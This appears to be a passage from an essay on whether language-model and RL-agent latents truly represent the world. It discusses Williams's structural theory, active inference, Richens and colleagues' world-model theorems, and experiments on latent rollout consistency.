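Structural theories hold that a latent is about whatever it mirrors, provided the system exploits the match. Williams divides exploitation into two questions: whether later processing responds to the relations among the latents, and whether the system succeeds because those relations match something outside it.

A study by Merullo and colleagues is relevant to the first question. They asked language models for the capital of Poland and found that one layer in effect added a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while a model was about to name China, it tended to name Beijing instead. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the remaining cases suggest that later layers respond to the relation between a country and its capital.

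The second question is whether a latent is about the world or the text. Sydney probably appears in text with Australia more often than Canberra does, and Lagos with Nigeria more often than Abuja, so a latent could match either the real capitals or these patterns in the text. Williams proposes adjusting the latents to match one more closely, then the other, and comparing how much each change improves the model's performance. If a model has been trained only to predict the next token, its performance is how well it predicts text, so by this test its latents could be about the real capitals only if matching them more closely improved its predictions. That could happen if, for example, the model imitated a writer who is bad at geography by starting from the correct capitals and then introducing errors.

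The closest experiment to this test so far used city coordinates. Chen and colleagues trained probes on two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and moved each city's code towards or away from its true position. Moving it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving it closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that neither model had been trained on human preferences, so the experiment should have measured how probable the answers were in text, not whether they were correct. The experiment also didn't compare the real map with one based on how often cities appear together.

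That comparison matters because the two maps mostly agree. Suppose text puts Moscow 500 km too far west. Moving the model's code for Moscow 2,000 km east takes it away from both the text's position and the true one, so the damage to the model's forecasts doesn't show which position it was using. A better test would move the code from the text's position to the true one. If the forecasts improved, they would depend on the match with real geography, and under the structural theory the original code would be a mistake about the city. If the forecasts got worse, the code would be about the pattern in text and would be correct as it stands. Nobody seems to have run this test, so it is still unclear what the structural theory implies about Moscow.

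Even a clear result would not explain why one point on the map stands for Moscow and another for Warsaw. As with the four towns, the distances alone may not determine which point stands for which city. In a rat's brain, each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, which ties the cell to that place. The connections between the cells mirror the layout of the places. In some models of route planning, the rat uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal, and it succeeds if it gets there. In a language model, the word "Moscow" ties the code to the city, and success depends on predicting the next token or on a judge's opinion of the answer.

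## Would acting on the world close the gap?

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think language models can't understand the world as animals do because they don't act in it during pretraining and learn from the results. A rat that misjudges the way to its food goes hungry and can try another way, whereas a language model that places Moscow too far west is corrected only if the error makes the text harder to predict. Acting can provide evidence that a written record lacks, but a learner can sometimes get the same evidence from other people's actions. A system can also act successfully while its latents predict the world badly.

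### Models that have to control something

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, in *Generating meaning* (2024), compare brains with systems such as language models. Both contain generative models, which predict the data that a given state of the world would produce. But an animal has to control what happens to its body to stay alive, so its model must also predict the sensory consequences of its actions. Each action then tests the model. For example, when an animal grabs a branch, it finds out whether its expectations about the branch were wrong. Pezzulo and colleagues conclude that this connects an animal's model to its body and the world, while a passively trained model lacks that connection.

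The argument comes from active inference, a theory that treats perception, action and learning as forms of prediction. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, point out that almost every sensation follows an action, such as an eye movement, so even looking is active. They add that simple organisms have signals that let them distinguish the effects of their own movements from events they didn't cause.

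An agent needs that distinction to learn from its actions. Suppose a forecaster at the original weather station pushes the needle to LOW and then reads it as usual. The forecaster will put the probability of a storm at 62.5%, when it is still 27.5%. To avoid this mistake, the forecaster has to treat its push as coming from outside the system it is learning about.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that language models fit active inference except that they lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects. They expected that this loop might soon close, and that models might then reduce their prediction errors by changing the world. Changing the world would not necessarily teach them anything about causes. For example, a forecaster that can move a barometer's needle can make its forecasts of the reading come true without learning what causes storms.

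### Learning from other people's actions

A model that reads the keeper's notes on random pushes of the needle gets the same evidence as the keeper, but only because the pushes were random. In the simplified log's world where a hidden condition C causes both the needle reading and the storm, the keeper might sense C and sometimes push the needle to match it, without recording why. Storms would then follow 88.7% of the pushes to 1 and only 11.3% of the pushes to 0, and a reader who assumed the pushes were random would conclude that the needle causes the storms. An agent that chose its own pushes by coin toss would see storms after about half of its pushes in either direction. About 20 pushes to 1 would usually be enough to identify the cause, since the agent should see around 10 storms if it is C and 16 if it is the needle.

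Much of what people write about their actions has this problem. For example, doctors may give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, and their notes may leave out some of what they noticed. An agent has better access to the reasons for its own choices than to the reasons for other people's, and it can also choose at random. But it still has to be able to change the right variable, which a weather forecaster, for example, can't do with storms.

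Passive training can also teach a model how to investigate causes. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) considers systems that learn only from data but can interact with their surroundings afterwards. Weather station logs could record keepers pushing each instrument, watching what happens and then using whatever works. A model trained to continue logs from a hundred such stations could learn this procedure. At a new station, if its outputs moved the instruments, it could use the procedure to find causes that were in none of the logs. Its parameters would hold the method, but its activations would reflect the new station's causes only after it received the results.

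The paper reports that passive learners can acquire such strategies, particularly when the training data includes explanations. It does not establish whether this would work in practice in less simplified environments, and it notes that active learning can be much more efficient. It also predicts that fine-tuning language models in an active setting will make their causal strategies more robust.

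*Shared worlds, shared minds* concedes that a large and varied enough dataset might make acting on the world unnecessary. The main reason it gives for doubting this is that a model trained on human data is confined to what people know and express. That claim is too strong, because travellers' logs can contain enough information to work out a river's length even if none of the travellers knows it.

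### What an adaptable agent must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that connects good decisions in changed conditions to causal knowledge. The theorem is about an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected payoff and the best possible one. If the regret stays low across a large enough set of changes to the environment, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the payoff, including which variables influence which, and with what probabilities.

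The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent knows what has changed, though it doesn't get to retrain afterwards.
- The set of changes covers every variable in the environment. It includes setting a variable to a value or transforming it without regard to the others, and choosing between such changes at random.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent's decision affects its payoff but not the environment.

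Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments, because finely balanced exceptions exist.

The weather station shows how decisions can reveal a causal effect. Suppose a forecaster must announce STORM or CALM before seeing any entries, and earns one point if it is right. We tell it that with probability q somebody will push the needle to LOW, and that otherwise something will create a storm. If air pressure causes storms and the needle does not, the chance of a storm is

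(1 − q) + 0.275q.

The best forecast switches from STORM to CALM when this chance falls below one half, at q ≈ 0.69. We can vary q to find where the forecast switches, then calculate the 27.5% from that value without asking the forecaster for a probability. If the needle caused storms, pushing it to LOW would give a 62.5% chance of a storm, and the best forecast would be STORM for every q.

If the forecaster is allowed a regret of 0.05 points, it could switch anywhere between q ≈ 0.66 and q ≈ 0.72, and we would estimate the effect of the push at between 24% and 31%. Richens and Everitt show that, in general, errors in such estimates grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. These errors may make some weak causal links impossible to recover.

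The forecaster in this example never touches the weather station and only has to predict correctly what happens when something else does. So the theorem supports the claim that causal knowledge is important, but not the claim that an agent must act to get it. The theorem assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment. Richens and Everitt say this assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment.

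The theorem also doesn't show that an agent can learn to adapt in this way. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn this if its training data don't determine the causal model. A model trained only on the original log therefore can't become such a forecaster.

The theorem also doesn't show that a network has a particular latent. Richens and Everitt call the agent's decisions "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, meaning that someone could work out one from the other. A network might store its switching points separately and still meet the theorem's conditions. The agent must also be told about changes to hidden variables, and a message like "something has set the pressure to low" already identifies the cause. The theorem doesn't imply that the same network has a latent for pressure when it reads an ordinary log.

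### Agents that can reach many goals

A later theorem considers agents that pursue a variety of goals, instead of agents that face changes in their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximation of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, where the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other.

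The proof uses choices between competing goals. Suppose a pump starts on 80% of attempts. Before a robot makes 100 attempts, it must raise its left arm to choose the goal "at most k starts" or its right arm to choose "more than k starts". A robot that chooses well will pick "more than k" for every k up to 79 and "at most k" from 80 onwards. The k at which it switches shows how reliable it expects the pump to be.

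More generally, let p be one of the transition probabilities. Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to n successive parts, and achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Its choices then determine an estimate of p with an error of at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error falls from 0.19 at n = 11 to 0.06 at n = 101. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that completely failed at some goals.

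Agents that are only good at reaching a state in the next step are exempt. The paper proves that their choices reveal nothing useful about the transition probabilities. This result doesn't apply directly to next-token prediction, because a language model outputs a probability for each token, while the exempt agent outputs only an action.

This theorem concerns a weaker kind of causal knowledge than the earlier theorem. If the needle and the weather change in the same step, we can't tell from the transition probabilities whether the needle changes the weather or the weather moves the needle. An agent could plan perfectly without knowing this, as long as none of its actions changes only one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

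The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so it doesn't cover hidden causes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that choose their actions partly at random, and shows that a smaller set of goals is enough. But if two hidden mechanisms produce the same observations after every possible sequence of actions, an agent pursuing observable goals would do equally well with either, so we can't tell from its choices which one is real.

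Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's choices encode a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Their method does not use activations, so a probe might find no latent that behaves like the pump's reliability, even though the agent's choices reveal it.

### High rewards and poor forecasts

Some artificial agents have a separate component that predicts how their latents will change after an action, so researchers can test the predictions directly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, did this for three systems. They call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows state s after action a, r(s) the latent that the network forms for state s, and f̂ the network's own prediction from a latent and an action. Then

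f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state and action,

and different states must have different latents.

For a cart with a pole hinged to it, the first condition is that pushing the cart and then encoding a picture of it gives the same latent as encoding a picture first and letting the network predict the effect of the push. The second condition is that the latent keeps everything about the state, including how fast the cart and pole are moving. Together, the conditions describe a structural match between the latents and the system, in both its states and the changes between them.

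To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave each network a series of actions but no new observations. They compared the latents it predicted with the ones it formed from the real observations. Latent rollout consistency is the R² between the two, with 100% as a perfect score. A network could score well by making all its latents trivially easy to predict, so the researchers trained probes to check that the latents still contained the physical state.

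DreamerV3 learns latents from which it can reconstruct what it sees. TD-MPC2 doesn't reconstruct anything, but like DreamerV3 it learns from rewards. LeWM learns to predict its next latent without any rewards, and a planner later uses those predictions to choose actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each system to swing up a pendulum, to swing up the pole on the cart and to steer a jointed arm. One version of each system received the true physical state and another received camera images. For the cart and pole, consistency ten steps ahead was as follows:

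| System | True state | Images | Images plus true velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | no improvement |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards while predicting their own latents badly, even over ten steps (a fifth of a second). Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities greatly improved its predictions but hardly changed its reward.

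The probes recovered velocities less accurately than positions. Across the three tasks, their errors for positions were mostly between 0% and 7% of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets. For velocities they were between 3% and 22%, and much larger for networks trained on images than for those given the state. This makes sense because a single image shows where the pole is but not which way it is swinging. When the researchers cut the input of TD-MPC2 and LeWM from three images to one, the velocity error rose to about 130%.

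Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest two ways a system could control a pole whose motion it can't predict. It may have learned shortcuts for the task, or the parts of the network that choose and evaluate actions may contain information that the prediction component lacks. The system also receives a new image after each action, so it can correct a bad prediction before the error grows. *Shared worlds, shared minds* similarly holds that a brain needs a model that supports useful interaction, "not necessarily a high-fidelity map of the world". If so, learning by acting may favor latents that keep what matters for the task and drop the rest of the physical state.

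LeWM had the opposite problem. When it learned from images, its predictions ten steps ahead were good, but its reward on the cart and pole was only 151, compared with 757 when it received the true state. Swinging up the pole takes longer than the researchers' 30-step forecasts, so good predictions over a fraction of a second weren't enough.

Missing velocities aren't the only reason LeWM fails. In another test, the researchers gave it the full physical state, scrambled with a reversible function so that no information was lost. LeWM solved the task with no scrambling or one layer of it, but failed with two. Enough information in the data therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find latents that match the state.

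According to the paper's abstract, none of the systems solves its task by faithfully modeling the environment. This claim seems too strong for LeWM when it received the true state as input. On the cart and pole task, its consistency was 99.9% even 30 steps ahead, its velocity error was 0.73%, and it earned a high reward. The claim is better supported for networks that learned from images.

The tests used random actions, which may have led to situations that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 rarely met while learning their tasks. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation for their poor results, because the versions that received the true state did well in the same tests. The environments were also very simple and fully deterministic. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, not as a finding about all such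 systems.

These counterexamples don't contradict Richens and colleagues' theorem, which concerns agents that can reach many different goals. Each of these systems had learned only one task in one environment. The theorem also allows the knowledge to be anywhere in the agent, but latent rollout consistency tests only the component that is supposed to predict.

### Images, tools and language models

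Developers now train many language models on images as well as text. *Shared worlds, shared minds* raises the possibility that models with access to vision and to signals from a body could develop a more grounded understanding of notions such as force and temperature. Pictures can record details that a writer would leave out, but even a million photographs of the weather station, showing the needle down and the storm outside, wouldn't reveal what happens when somebody pushes the needle.

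Reinforcement learning with tools comes closer to what active inference requires. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the result becomes part of the model's input, so the model can use it to choose the next command. A checker then scores the outcome, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more probable.

This kind of training usually rewards the model for succeeding, not for predicting what a command will do. A model might learn which commands work without forming an accurate latent for the state of the computer, much as TD-MPC2 controlled the pole without predicting it well. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) argues that research on language-model agents has focused almost exclusively on how agents choose actions. It trains language models to simulate how an agent's surroundings respond, and considers both a separate simulator and a single model that predicts and acts.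 Training a model to predict the results of actions rewards it more directly for tracking the state that determines those results.

Direct evidence on whether acting changes a model's latents is hard to find, and better performance on agent tasks wouldn't show that they had changed. Researchers could get such evidence by adapting the test of latent rollout consistency. Suppose a model writes a command that deletes a file. Before the result arrives, researchers could use a probe to check whether the activations encode the file as present or gone. They could then change that latent and see whether the model's next command changed to match. Running the same test before and after reinforcement learning would show whether acting had improved the latent or only the choice of commands.

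If the checker measures what actually happened to the file, training also selects for tracking the file rather than a judge's opinion of it. This matters on theories that tie a representation's content to its function. But it would apply only to things involved in the model's actions and rewards. Deleting files, for example, gives a model no new evidence about whether a barometer needle causes storms.

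### What this might mean for minds

Pezzulo and colleagues argue that testing a model by acting on the world provides an essential foundation for "genuine understanding". Whether this conclusion holds depends on what understanding requires. If it requires only a causal model that works in changed conditions, the forecaster in Richens and Everitt's theorem would understand the weather without acting on it.

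*Shared worlds, shared minds* points to another thing language models may lack, which is a model of what is good or bad for them. Organisms learn this by sensing the state of their own bodies. A system with no needs could have a perfect causal model and still lack it. If understanding requires that things matter to the system, then better velocity estimates or a better map of cities would not be enough.

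Consciousness is a separate question. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* adopts the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. The paper distinguishes consciousness from intelligence and holds that consciousness is not primarily about what a system does. On that view, neither good forecasts nor successful actions can establish that a system is conscious.

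In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers discussed several objections to consciousness in language models. One was that the models represent only text, whereas a conscious system would need to represent the world. Chalmers replied that predicting text well may require a model of the world, and that research on networks' internal states gave some evidence of such models. The first part of his reply resembles Sutskever's argument, which fails for the original weather log, so his reply depends heavily on what researchers find inside the models.

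Even if a world model is necessary for consciousness, it can hardly be sufficient. When LeWM receives the true physical state, it predicts the cart and pole almost perfectly 30 steps ahead, but few people would take that as a sign that it feels anything.
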